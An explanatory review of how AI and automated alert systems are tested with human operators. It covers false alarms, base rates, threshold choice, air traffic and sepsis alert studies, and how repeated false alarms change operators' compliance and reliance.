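# Testing AI alerts with human operators: false alarms, unclear rationales and crews under stress

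## What operator-in-the-loop testing of AI alerts is

In operator-in-the-loop testing, the people who will use a monitoring system, or stand-ins for them, work with it in a simulator or other controlled setting, usually before it goes live. The system monitors a plant, ship, patient or computer network and raises alerts, which many industries call alarms, when something may need a person's attention. The participants decide what to do about each alert, often with little time and other work to do. Experimenters measure how they respond when the system is right and when it is wrong, and usually introduce some of the wrong alerts on purpose.

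The evidence comes from chemical process plants, nuclear control rooms, air traffic control, ships, spacecraft, hospitals, uninhabited vehicles and the security operations centres that defend networks against attack. In many of these experiments, a set of rules or a script stood in for the AI, so it matters what raised the alerts in each one.

### One alert, from sensor to action

A plant that makes formaldehyde stores methanol in a tank. As pumps draw methanol out, nitrogen flows in to keep up the pressure. If the nitrogen stops, the pressure falls, air can enter the tank, and in the worst case the tank implodes. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people handle faults of this kind in a simulated control room. An imagined alert in the same room passes through the following stages.

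Transmitters on the tank send readings of pressure and nitrogen flow. If one has drifted or stuck, everything downstream starts from a false picture.

A model turns the readings into a score for how likely a fault is, such as 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score can be wrong because the training data contained no similar fault. Serious faults are rare, and examples are hard to get. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), which presents a trained detector for reactor data, lists the scarcity of abnormal events and the lack of real-world data among the problems it addresses.

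Engineers have set the system to raise an alert above a threshold of 0.8. The system would not have raised this alert at a threshold of 0.9, and at 0.5 it might have raised several false alarms this week.

The alert is a chime and a flashing line on a screen. Operators can overlook it, especially in an alarm flood, when one fault sets off many alarms almost at once.

The alert comes with a rationale, which is whatever the system shows or says about why it raised the alert. In this example, the rationale is "nitrogen flow low, primary supply valve probably failed". A rationale can be missing, too vague to act on, or wrong. If the alert is true but the rationale names the pump instead of the valve, it sends the operator to the wrong equipment.

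The operator checks the alert by opening the nitrogen display and comparing the flow with the valve position. She may skip this because the system has been right all week. She may also check against the same stuck transmitter that produced the score, in which case a match doesn't confirm that the score is right.

She tells the shift supervisor, and the crew decides to switch to the backup nitrogen supply. Crews can decide late, choose the wrong procedure, or each assume that someone else is handling the problem.

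The operator then has to act on the decision. In Amazu and colleagues' simulated plant, the backup nitrogen supply starts slowly, so the operator also has to regulate the pump to hold the pressure until it catches up. An operator who decides correctly but sets the pump wrong can still lose the tank.

A test on stored data covers the score and the threshold. Everything from the chime onwards needs people.

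### The terms, in the same control room

An alert system has four possible outcomes at any moment, depending on whether the fault is there and whether the system raises an alert.

| | The nitrogen supply has failed | The nitrogen supply is working |
|---|---|---|
| **The system raises an alert** | Hit: the crew has a true warning | False alarm: the crew looks for a fault that does not exist |
| **The system stays silent** | Miss: pressure falls with no warning | Correct rejection: nothing happens, rightly |

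A nuisance alert can be correct and still be of little use to the operator. Suppose a technician lowers the tank pressure for maintenance and the low-pressure alert sounds. The pressure really is low, but nobody needs to do anything. In *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025) judge whether an alarm is false by whether the event happened, and whether it is a nuisance by what the information is worth to the operator. They list tightly coupled equipment, small fluctuations and information unrelated to safety as common causes of nuisance alarms. When testing alerts, an engineer can count false alarms from plant records, but counting nuisance alerts requires finding out what the operator already knew.

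Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect or underuse "disuse", and they identified false alarms as a common cause of disuse. When counting errors, misuse is accepting wrong advice and disuse is rejecting correct advice. An operator who switches to backup nitrogen because of a false report of a failed valve has misused the system. Silencing a true alert because the last five were false is disuse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) applies both terms to naval personnel who search sonar images of the sea floor with an aid that highlights likely threats. Misuse there could mean disregarding evidence that a highlighted object is harmless, and disuse would mean ignoring the highlights.

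Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, and it causes much misuse. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article about hiring decisions, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias leads to errors of omission, as when an operator overlooks a falling pressure trend because no alert has sounded, and errors of commission, as when she acts on a false alert although the flow gauge reads normal. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, decision support with alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8% when it was correct and raised them by 86.6% when it was incorrect.

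Workload is the attention and effort that the job demands of an operator. It is higher when a nitrogen alert arrives during an alarm flood, with the telephone ringing, than when the same alert arrives alone on a quiet night. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and where it is heading. For example, an operator may know that the tank pressure is dropping because of the nitrogen supply, and that air will get in if nobody acts. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, modelled situation awareness in nuclear plants from 212 reports of operational events and found that training quality and stress were the main drivers of its loss. Event reports are only indirect evidence of what an operator knew at the time, which is one reason to measure situation awareness in a simulator.

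### Why a model's accuracy does not settle the matter

Developers normally begin by running a model on stored cases with known answers and counting how often it is right. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that these figures describe the algorithm alone and do not show what would happen once a person uses it. They write mainly about medicine, where the outcome that matters is the patient's, and in their framework the algorithm affects the patient only through the doctor's decision. Similarly, even a perfect alert about the methanol tank has no effect on the pressure if the operator ignores it.

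An AI's accuracy on its own is not enough to predict how accurate people will be when they use it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an earlier experiment in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks, with the same interface and pool of participants. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying bird images, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits both results but remains a hypothesis.

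The wider analysis pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each effect as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI alone beat the person alone, but gained 0.46 over the person where the person alone was better.

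For a control room, the first of those figures may be the relevant one. If law or safety requires a human decision, the AI cannot operate alone, so the practical comparison is between a crew with the system and a crew without it. The experiments also drew on doctors, students and online workers doing mostly short decision tasks, and their results varied enormously. Because their average is weak evidence about any particular crew, there is a fairly good case for testing that crew directly.

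Which cases each side gets wrong partly explains the gap. Suppose that out of 100 faults, the model misses 10 and an operator working without it misses 20. If the operator also misses all 10 of the model's missed faults, the pair will miss those 10 even if they act on every correct detection. If the two sets of misses don't overlap, the pair could miss none, with the same individual accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found a similar pattern in experiments. AI assistance brought relatively small gains in the domain where the AI's errors correlated most strongly with people's.

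*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) shows that a more accurate classifier can produce a worse result for the team than a less accurate one. This can happen when the more accurate classifier does better on cases that the operator would have checked anyway but makes more errors on cases that she accepts unchecked.

Engineers often say that one can "trust" a system when they mean that it performs well. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a position paper on nuclear process control, would call that "trustworthiness" and keep "trust" for the user's attitude. A user may trust a system that gives wrong answers and distrust one that is always right. Tests on stored data provide evidence only about trustworthiness.

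In Amazu and colleagues' study, an AI aid made its clearest difference in the easier scenarios, which a fault-detection score could not have shown. The participants were mostly chemical engineering students, not experienced operators, in four groups with different kinds of support. One group had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and another had these plus an AI aid that detected faults early, described the likely consequences and gave shortened recovery steps. In the two simpler scenarios, both involving a tank, the group with the AI reacted and recovered faster and faced fewer alarms. In the third, a reactor cooling fault with an alarm flood, the only statistically significant difference was that the group with the AI acknowledged more alarms. However, the analysis included only 21 people per group, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

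Operators learn from experience with a system, for better or worse, and even trials with people can miss this if they treat every alert as the first. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes over repeated exposure.

Model-only evaluation is still useful if its scope is clear. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) replayed real official weather alerts to test whether a language-model assistant would deny that they existed or report danger where there was none. It makes no claim about how users would respond. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), a plan for a control room at the CERN physics laboratory, would measure the assistant's accuracy and speed separately from the operators' workload and trust.

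### What trained models change

A traditional alarm compares one reading with one fixed limit. When a low-pressure alarm sounds, the operator knows that the pressure has fallen below its limit. A trained model may combine pressure, flow, pump power and the recent trend of each, and raise an alert while every reading is still within its own limit. This can give the operator more time to respond, but the operator can no longer confirm or refute the alert by checking one gauge.

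The aid in the formaldehyde simulator was a hybrid. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, describe how it joined an influence diagram, a network of causes and decisions that experts built partly from the physical equations of the plant, to a reinforcement-learning agent, which learned control settings by trial and error. The diagram estimates the probability of each possible plant state h from the readings and then rates each available action a by its expected utility:

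EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings)

Here U(a, h) is the value of taking action a when the plant is in state h, and the sum runs over all the states. The aid selects the action with the highest total. An engineer can inspect this part of the aid line by line. The neural network's learned settings have no such derivation, so an operator who asks why the aid recommends a particular value may not get a short answer.

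Bye borrows a distinction between two kinds of transparency from earlier work on automation. "Seeing-into" transparency means explaining a system's inner workings, and he does not expect it of AI. "Seeing-through" transparency, which he thinks may be achievable, means explaining the system's function to the user, including the reasons and judgement behind a conclusion. The nitrogen rationale above is an attempt at the second kind.

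A trained model's performance also depends on how closely current data resemble the data it was trained on. If a plant replaces a pump, a fixed limit on tank pressure still works the same way, but a model trained on the old pump's behaviour may start to score normal operation as a fault, or a fault as normal. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a usually reliable system makes a confident wrong prediction on an unfamiliar case and a busy clinician does not question it. The error is hard to catch because the system has been reliable until then.

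Language models add another difficulty because they can write the rationale as well as raise the alert. Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate a conventional machine-learning algorithm to give the same output for the same input, whereas a language model can hallucinate, or produce false statements. He writes that an answer that is right 94% of the time may do for some purposes, but nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Fluent prose may also make errors harder to notice, since "primary supply valve probably failed" reads just as smoothly when the valve is working. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation reduces the effort people put into finding another interpretation, and so makes uncritical acceptance more likely.

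Developers are already designing AI aids for nuclear control rooms. *NuHF Claw* (2026) describes a language-model system to support procedures there, with a probabilistic gate meant to constrain unsafe recommendations and leave the final decision to the operator. Long-term simulator trials with active control-room crews are still at the planning stage.

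## Why an accurate detector can still give mostly false alarms

Suppose the detector on the methanol tank catches 99% of nitrogen failures and raises no alert on 99% of checks when the supply is working. If the supply fails on one check in 1,000, about 91% of alerts will still be false. Signal detection theory describes how well such a detector separates faults from normal running, and a short formula then gives the share of its alerts that are true.

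### Two distributions and a threshold

Signal detection theory began in research on perception, where a listener might have to pick out one tone among others. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) applies it to the alerts that warn controllers of converging aircraft. The theory applies equally well to the tank.

The detector usually gives low scores when the nitrogen supply is working, but a few scores are high because a pump starting up or a noisy transmitter can make normal readings resemble a fault. Real failures usually score higher, but some get the same scores as a working supply, so no threshold perfectly separates failures from normal operation.

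The share of failures that score above the threshold is the hit rate, H. The share of normal occasions that score above it is the false-alarm rate, F. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To get more hits without more false alarms, engineers have to separate the scores of failures from those of normal occasions more clearly, for example with a better sensor or a better model.

The distance between the humps is the detector's discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"):

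d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a normal, bell-shaped curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. The tank detector's d′ is about 4.65, because z(0.99) is 2.33 and z(0.01) is −2.33. The formula assumes that both humps are normal curves of equal width, which is only approximately true of real scores.

The position of the threshold has its own measure, the response bias:

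c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

When c is 0, the proportion of faults the detector misses equals the proportion of normal occasions on which it gives a false alarm. A negative c means it leans towards alerting, and a positive c means it leans towards silence. Two detectors with the same d′ can behave very differently because their thresholds differ.

### What happens when events are rare

An operator who hears the chime wants to know how likely it is that the alert is true. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends on the base rate, p, as well as on the detector:

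PPV = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F)

The numerator is the share of all checks that produce a true alert, and the denominator adds the share that produce a false one. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so F, however small, applies to nearly every check.

In 10,000 checks with a base rate of 0.001, there are 10 real failures and 9,990 normal occasions. On average, the detector catches 9.9 of the failures and gives 99.9 false alarms, so its PPV is 9.9 / 109.8, or 9%. Raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate F falls to 0.001, with d′ still at 4.65, lowers z(H) to 4.65 − 3.09 = 1.56, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 0.94.

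| Per 10,000 checks | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Response bias, c | 0 | 0.76 |
| True alerts | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| False alarms | 99.9 | 10.0 |
| Missed failures | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| PPV | 9% | 48% |

The higher threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, so an operator can now expect nearly half of the alerts to be true. But the detector also misses about 6 in 100 failures instead of 1.

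A detector's PPV can differ greatly between settings because it depends on how often real events occur. For *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2014), Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton built four versions of a simulated alarm for a laboratory mining game, all with a d′ of about 2.32. The most sensitive version detected 91% of real events and gave false alarms on 15% of the other checks, while the strictest detected 67% and gave false alarms on 3%. If half of all checks were real events, their PPVs would be 86% and 96%, but if only one check in 100 were real, they would be 6% and 18%.

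Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the base-rate argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. They accepted that radars had become cheap and reliable and that detection algorithms had become accurate. However, perfect detection is hard in practice, and collisions are very rare relative to driving time. Even a system with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate will therefore give mostly false warnings. Because drivers dislike false warnings, an accurate system may do little to prevent crashes.

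Writing the formula as odds shows how severe the problem is:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [p / (1 − p)] × [H / F]

H can't exceed 1, so once a detector catches most events, further gains in H hardly change the PPV. For half the alerts to be true, F has to be roughly as small as p. If the real event occurs once in a million checks, the detector can raise only about one false alarm per million checks.

Designers can also raise p by warning of something more common than the accident. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite such a proposal from research on car collision warnings, with loss of safe separation as an example. This makes more alerts technically true, but some will concern situations that would have ended harmlessly anyway.

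People use "false-alarm rate" for two different quantities, so a vendor and a control-room crew can correctly quote different figures for the same system. In signal detection theory, it means the share of normal occasions that set off an alert, which is 1% for the tank detector at the lower threshold. In accident reports, and among operators, it often means the share of alerts that are false, which is 91% for the same detector.

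### Choosing the threshold

A designer can choose a threshold by comparing the expected cost of alerting with the expected cost of staying silent. Let q be the probability that the fault is real, given the score and the base rate. If the system alerts, the expected cost is (1 − q) times the cost of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the expected cost is q times the cost of a miss. Counting hits and correct rejections as free, the system should alert when

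q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a nitrogen failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless check, the tank system should alert whenever the chance of a failure exceeds about 0.1%. Most of its alerts will then be false, as they should be under this rule. The higher threshold in the example avoids 90 false alarms but misses about half a failure more, which is roughly 180 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The lower threshold is therefore better only if a miss is more than about 180 times as bad as a false alarm.

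Designers set thresholds low mainly because a miss can do much more harm than a false alarm. In air traffic control, as Allendoerfer and colleagues explain, a miss can end in a collision, while a false alarm may mean that a controller moves an aircraft unnecessarily. The alerts therefore activate on relatively little evidence. Fear of blame also favors more alerts, because supervisors and controllers worry that they will have to answer for it if they suppress an alert and an error follows.

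Designers also want early warnings, which rely on weaker evidence. Epic, which sells hospital record systems and a sepsis prediction model, told Becker's Hospital Review that customers set their own thresholds and that "a lower threshold would result in more timely alerts".

Aircraft conflict alerts involve the same trade-off. The system projects each aircraft's path forward for a set time, called the look-ahead time, and alerts if any projected positions are too close together. The look-ahead has to leave time for the controller to notice the alert, read the altitudes, decide and radio the pilot, and then for the pilot and the aircraft to respond. Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 20 seconds, and probably more. Suppose two aircraft are heading for the same point, but one is due to turn away in 12 seconds. A system without the flight plan will project both paths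 straight ahead and raise an unnecessary alert. A shorter look-ahead would produce fewer of these premature alerts but more late ones. Giving the system the flight plan could reduce both, because it improves discrimination.

The cost rule assumes that each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, independent of the others. But if frequent false alarms make people slower to act on true ones, each false alarm also makes later true alerts less useful. For this reason, Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that where nuisance alerts are common, leaving them on may be riskier than suppressing them.

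### Several detectors on one console

Engineers usually set thresholds one system at a time, but operators receive the alerts from all of them. If the tank detector checks once an hour, its 10,000 checks take about fourteen months, and its 100 false alarms arrive about one every four days. A console with 20 such detectors, each monitoring different equipment, produces 2,000 false alarms over the same period, or nearly five a day. No supplier is at fault, and each detector's PPV is still 9%.

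The PPV also depends on how engineers combine two detectors that look for the same fault. Suppose a second detector has the same hit and false-alarm rates as the first and makes its errors independently. If the console alerts when either detector does, it misses almost no faults, but the PPV falls from 9% to about 5%. If it alerts only when both do, the hit rate falls to 98% and the PPV rises to about 91%. Requiring both to alert helps less with real detectors, because their errors are seldom independent. For example, two models that read the same stuck transmitter may well give the same false alarm.

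Air traffic controllers normally work around alerts from many systems. Allendoerfer and colleagues list automation, communication and information systems at a controller's workstation, weather and airport equipment also found in towers, and supervisors' and maintenance systems nearby. Different teams may have designed these alerts and chosen their volume without considering the others. The report also cites a 1988 study of operating rooms, in which an alarm could sound as often as every 4.5 minutes and up to 75% were false or nuisance alarms.

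### Counts from air traffic control

Field studies confirm that most alerts can be unnecessary, although the figures depend heavily on which alerts the researchers counted. The alerts in the two studies below came from programmed calculations of aircraft positions and separation, not from trained AI models.

The US Federal Aviation Administration commissioned Allendoerfer and colleagues' study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna, in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. The team examined 607 conflict alerts, which warn that aircraft are about to get too close to each other, and 178 minimum safe altitude warnings, which are for aircraft about to fly too low for the area. They searched voice recordings from five minutes before each alert to five minutes after it for any controller message that dealt with the situation. If they found none, and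 no operational error followed, they classed the alert as a nuisance.

At en-route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, 62% of the conflict alerts and 91% of the altitude warnings were nuisances by this test. At terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports, the figures were 44% and 61%. When controllers responded to an alert, they had already spoken to the aircraft before it activated in about two-thirds of cases. Counting those alerts as redundant, the team estimated that as many as 87% of en-route conflict alerts and 97% of en-route altitude warnings gave controllers no useful information.

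Most of the alerts were correct by the algorithm's own rules, so these percentages are not its error rates. Many alerts involved military aircraft, training flights or helicopters whose movements controllers had agreed in advance. The percentages may also be higher than in ordinary traffic, because the team chose mainly the sectors and hours with the most alerts. The 91% comes from only 46 warnings. A controller who stayed silent may have judged the alert unimportant or may not have noticed it. None of the alerts in the sample, including any that controllers overlooked, led to an operational error.

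Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, applied a stricter test to a system in West African upper airspace. The system had more than eleven types of alarm. Between January and November 2023, it recorded 315 alarms of one type, the short-term conflict alert. Three experienced controllers checked how many aircraft each alert had involved and whether their separation had fallen below the minimum. They judged 313 of the 315 alerts (99.4%) to be false.

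In 258 of the false alerts, the system failed to merge an aircraft's radar position with the position the aircraft broadcast, so it displayed one aircraft as two and calculated a conflict between them, or between two such false positions. The other 55 involved two real aircraft a safe distance apart. Diack and colleagues attribute these mainly to controllers closing an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left the airspace. The system could then raise an alert when another aircraft passed safely above or below it.

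A higher threshold would not have solved the first of these problems. An aircraft and its duplicate appear at the same height with no distance between them, which looks more dangerous than almost any real conflict, so a higher threshold would probably have removed the two true alerts before the duplicates. The remedy is to fix the position data, and the authors recommend synchronising the two sources.

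Neither study could measure the hit rate properly, because both started from lists of alerts, which omit any conflicts the system missed. Counting misses requires a separate record of the conflicts that actually occurred.

### Hospital sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's sepsis model uses patient records to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, did poorly in several independent evaluations. The second version is a trained model that combines many decision trees. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using it.

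Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems. They measured discrimination by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To compare PPVs, they set the threshold in each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

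| Health system | Visits or stays with sepsis | AUROC | PPV per visit or stay | High scores for each one followed by sepsis within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 43 |

The model was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, yet a flagged patient there was less likely to have sepsis than a flagged patient in Oregon. The false-alarm rate was 4% at MetroHealth and 12% in Oregon, but sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon, which outweighed the higher false-alarm rate. The sensitivity and specificity figures correspond to a d′ between about 1.2 and 2.0, far below the 4.65 of the imaginary tank detector.

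The second version was clearly better than the first, which had a PPV of 7% to 14% in the same four systems at the same hit rate. But at least 74% of the patients the second version flagged did not go on to meet the criteria for sepsis, and it missed four in ten cases.

The figures in the last column of the table are much worse than the PPVs because they count every high score separately. A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, which a count per stay combines into one prediction. The count per score is closer to what a nurse experiences when alerts repeat, although hospitals can silence repeats for a few hours.

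The definition of a true alert also affects these results. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if they showed signs of organ dysfunction around the time of a suspected infection, identified from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Staff in the four systems could see the model's alerts, so if an alert prompted a doctor to order both, those orders may have helped the alert count as true. Early treatment could also have kept a patient from meeting the criteria, making a useful alert look false.

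In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using data from three Boston-area hospitals where the model was running in shadow mode. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of 31,951 hospitalisations. The model caught 62% of the cases and gave false alarms for 12.4% of the other patients, so its PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one. When Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the predictions hour by hour, the PPV fell to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. These hospitals used a general version of the model without local training, which may have lowered its performance.

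They also tested silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert. The hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts in patients who later developed sepsis had silenced the alerts that would have come closer to its onset.

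## How operators respond after repeated false alarms

In fourteen months with the tank detector at its lower threshold, an operator hears about 110 alerts, of which only 10 are true. By then she has probably settled into a habit. She may still check every alert, check only when she has time, or silence the chime without looking. She may also behave differently while the detector is silent, such as by looking at the nitrogen display more often because she no longer trusts the system. Ignoring alerts puts the tank at risk, while needless checking takes time from other work, so experimenters measure the two separately.

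### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher, distinguished compliance, the tendency to act when an alert sounds, from reliance, the tendency to assume all is well when no alert sounds. An operator who ignores the chime has low compliance, and one who keeps glancing at the nitrogen display between alerts has low reliance.

In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) set out to test Meyer's analysis, in which compliance should follow the PPV and reliance should follow the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of silent checks on which nothing is wrong. False alarms lower the PPV, and misses lower the NPV. If a system gives many false alarms and very few misses, a rational operator may become slower to act on its alerts but should still leave the instruments alone while it is silent.

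The tank detector is an extreme case. Most of its alerts are false, but it misses a failure in only about one of every 99,000 checks that raise no alert. The operator therefore has no reason to watch the nitrogen display between alerts, even if the chime has become tiresome.

### Experiments with scripted aids

Most tests of this prediction have people do a continuous task, such as steering, while they watch for faults with the help of an aid. Slow responses to alerts indicate low compliance. Poor steering while the aid is silent indicates low reliance, because the person is presumably looking at the fault display instead. The aids in the experiments below used scripts that set when they would be wrong, rather than trained models.

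Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control*, had participants fly a simulated uninhabited aircraft, search for targets on the ground and monitor the aircraft's systems. An aid was meant to sound an alert when a system failed. When the aid missed more failures, only the measures of reliance changed. More false alarms lowered compliance and seemed to lower reliance too, but the search task was not a sensitive enough measure to confirm this.

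In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) added eye tracking to a similar simulation with 39 student pilots. Each pilot faced ten system failures over nine flight legs. One group had no automated aid, another had a perfect one, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. One of these 60% reliable aids gave three false alarms and one miss, and the other gave three misses and one false alarm.

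When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with the perfect aid detected every failure, in 4.8 seconds on average. Those with the false-alarm-prone aid detected 42%, in 23.3 seconds, and those with the miss-prone aid detected 58%, in 14.8 seconds. Pilots with no aid did better than both of these groups, detecting 92% in 11.5 seconds. Eye tracking showed that pilots with the perfect aid first looked at the gauges 4.5 seconds after an alert, compared with 16 seconds for those with the false-alarm-prone aid. They then spent an estimated 7.5 seconds longer than the perfect-aid group examining the gauges. When the pilots had little else to do, every group detected every failure, and the three groups with an aid responded in about two to three seconds.

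These experiments included only a few errors of each kind, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley designed a test with many more for *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for readings outside a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds, so checking it took mental arithmetic. The gauge went out of range on half of the 80 trials. The students knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error to expect.

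| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Seconds to respond to a failure when the aid gave a true alert | 0.91 (no alert) | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Participants' discrimination, d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

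Misses did not lower compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid. False alarms lowered compliance by about 1.8 standard deviations, going by the reported t statistic. Students who had heard many false alarms took nearly twice as long to respond to a true alert as students with no aid took to find the fault themselves. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so responding more slowly did not prevent errors.

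Contrary to Meyer's prediction, false alarms also lowered reliance. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert. Yet their tracking error before any failure or alert averaged 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 in the groups with a perfect aid or none. On trials where nothing failed and the aid gave no alert, they tracked worse than the perfect-aid group by about 1.9 standard deviations. Each group had only eight students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their directions are fairly clear.

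Wiczorek and colleagues used aids that produced both false alarms and misses, because an aid that makes only one kind of error is unusual and the contrast between its perfect and imperfect cues might have drawn attention. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, a task meant to resemble screening luggage. Before each image, a red cue indicated a target or a green cue indicated none. Two groups used aids with a PPV of 90% and an NPV of either 75% or 95%, and two used aids with an NPV of 90% and a PPV of either 75% or 95%.

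They measured how far each cue shifted a student's response bias, c, from its level without cues:

compliance = c (no cues) − c (red cue)

reliance = c (green cue) − c (no cues)

A value of 0 means that the cue made no difference to the student's leaning towards "target" or "no target". Compliance was about the same at both levels of NPV, as Meyer's analysis predicts. Students relied on the green cue when the PPV was 95% but not at all when it was 75%. Reliance should have been the same, because green cues were right 90% of the time in both groups. The difference in PPV accounts for about a quarter of the variation in reliance between participants.

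The students also gave the cues too little weight. If they had always obeyed the better aids, their d′ would have been 3.03, but they averaged 2.05 in the first block with cues and 2.39 in the second. With the weaker aids, obeying would have given them 1.93, but they averaged 1.64 and then 1.46. No group gained anything by overruling the aid.

### Why false alarms sometimes leave reliance alone

Differences in measurement probably explain part of the disagreement. The aircraft simulations contained two or three errors of the main kind and a search task with occasional targets, whereas Dixon and colleagues had 32 errors and a continuous tracking score. The search task could easily have missed a drop in reliance that the tracking score picked up. The eye-tracking study found a hint of such a drop. Pilots with the perfect aid spent 6% of their time looking at the gauges, while those with the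 false-alarm-prone aid spent 11%, almost as much as the 13% of pilots with no aid. But the false-alarm-prone aid also missed one failure, which gave its users some reason to look.

The effort of checking matters too. Gauges in the earlier simulations had green and red zones that a pilot could read at a glance. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, a student who waited for an alert before looking at the gauge had to do arithmetic under time pressure, and alerts came on 72 of the 80 trials. Students may have looked at the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alert. If so, their apparent low reliance was partly a side effect of low compliance. Dixon and colleagues consider this possibility, but note that the students still took longer to respond, so any preparation helped them little.

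They also suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may come to see the system as generally error-prone without distinguishing the two kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this explanation. Their students saw a cue on every trial and learned immediately afterwards whether they had been right, which made both kinds of error equally visible, but the asymmetry remained. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest instead that people fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them stop relying on the absence of an alarm.

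Finally, lowering a threshold also reduces misses, which should raise reliance. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a result consistent with this. Student pilots did a tracking task while an alert warned them of aircraft on a collision course. The alert produced as many false alarms as misses for one group of 12, and four times as many false alarms as misses for another 12. The group with more false alarms tracked better, with an average error of 245 against 274, and was much better at telling conflicts from safe passes (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89). Its responses were about a second slower in some conditions but no slower overall.

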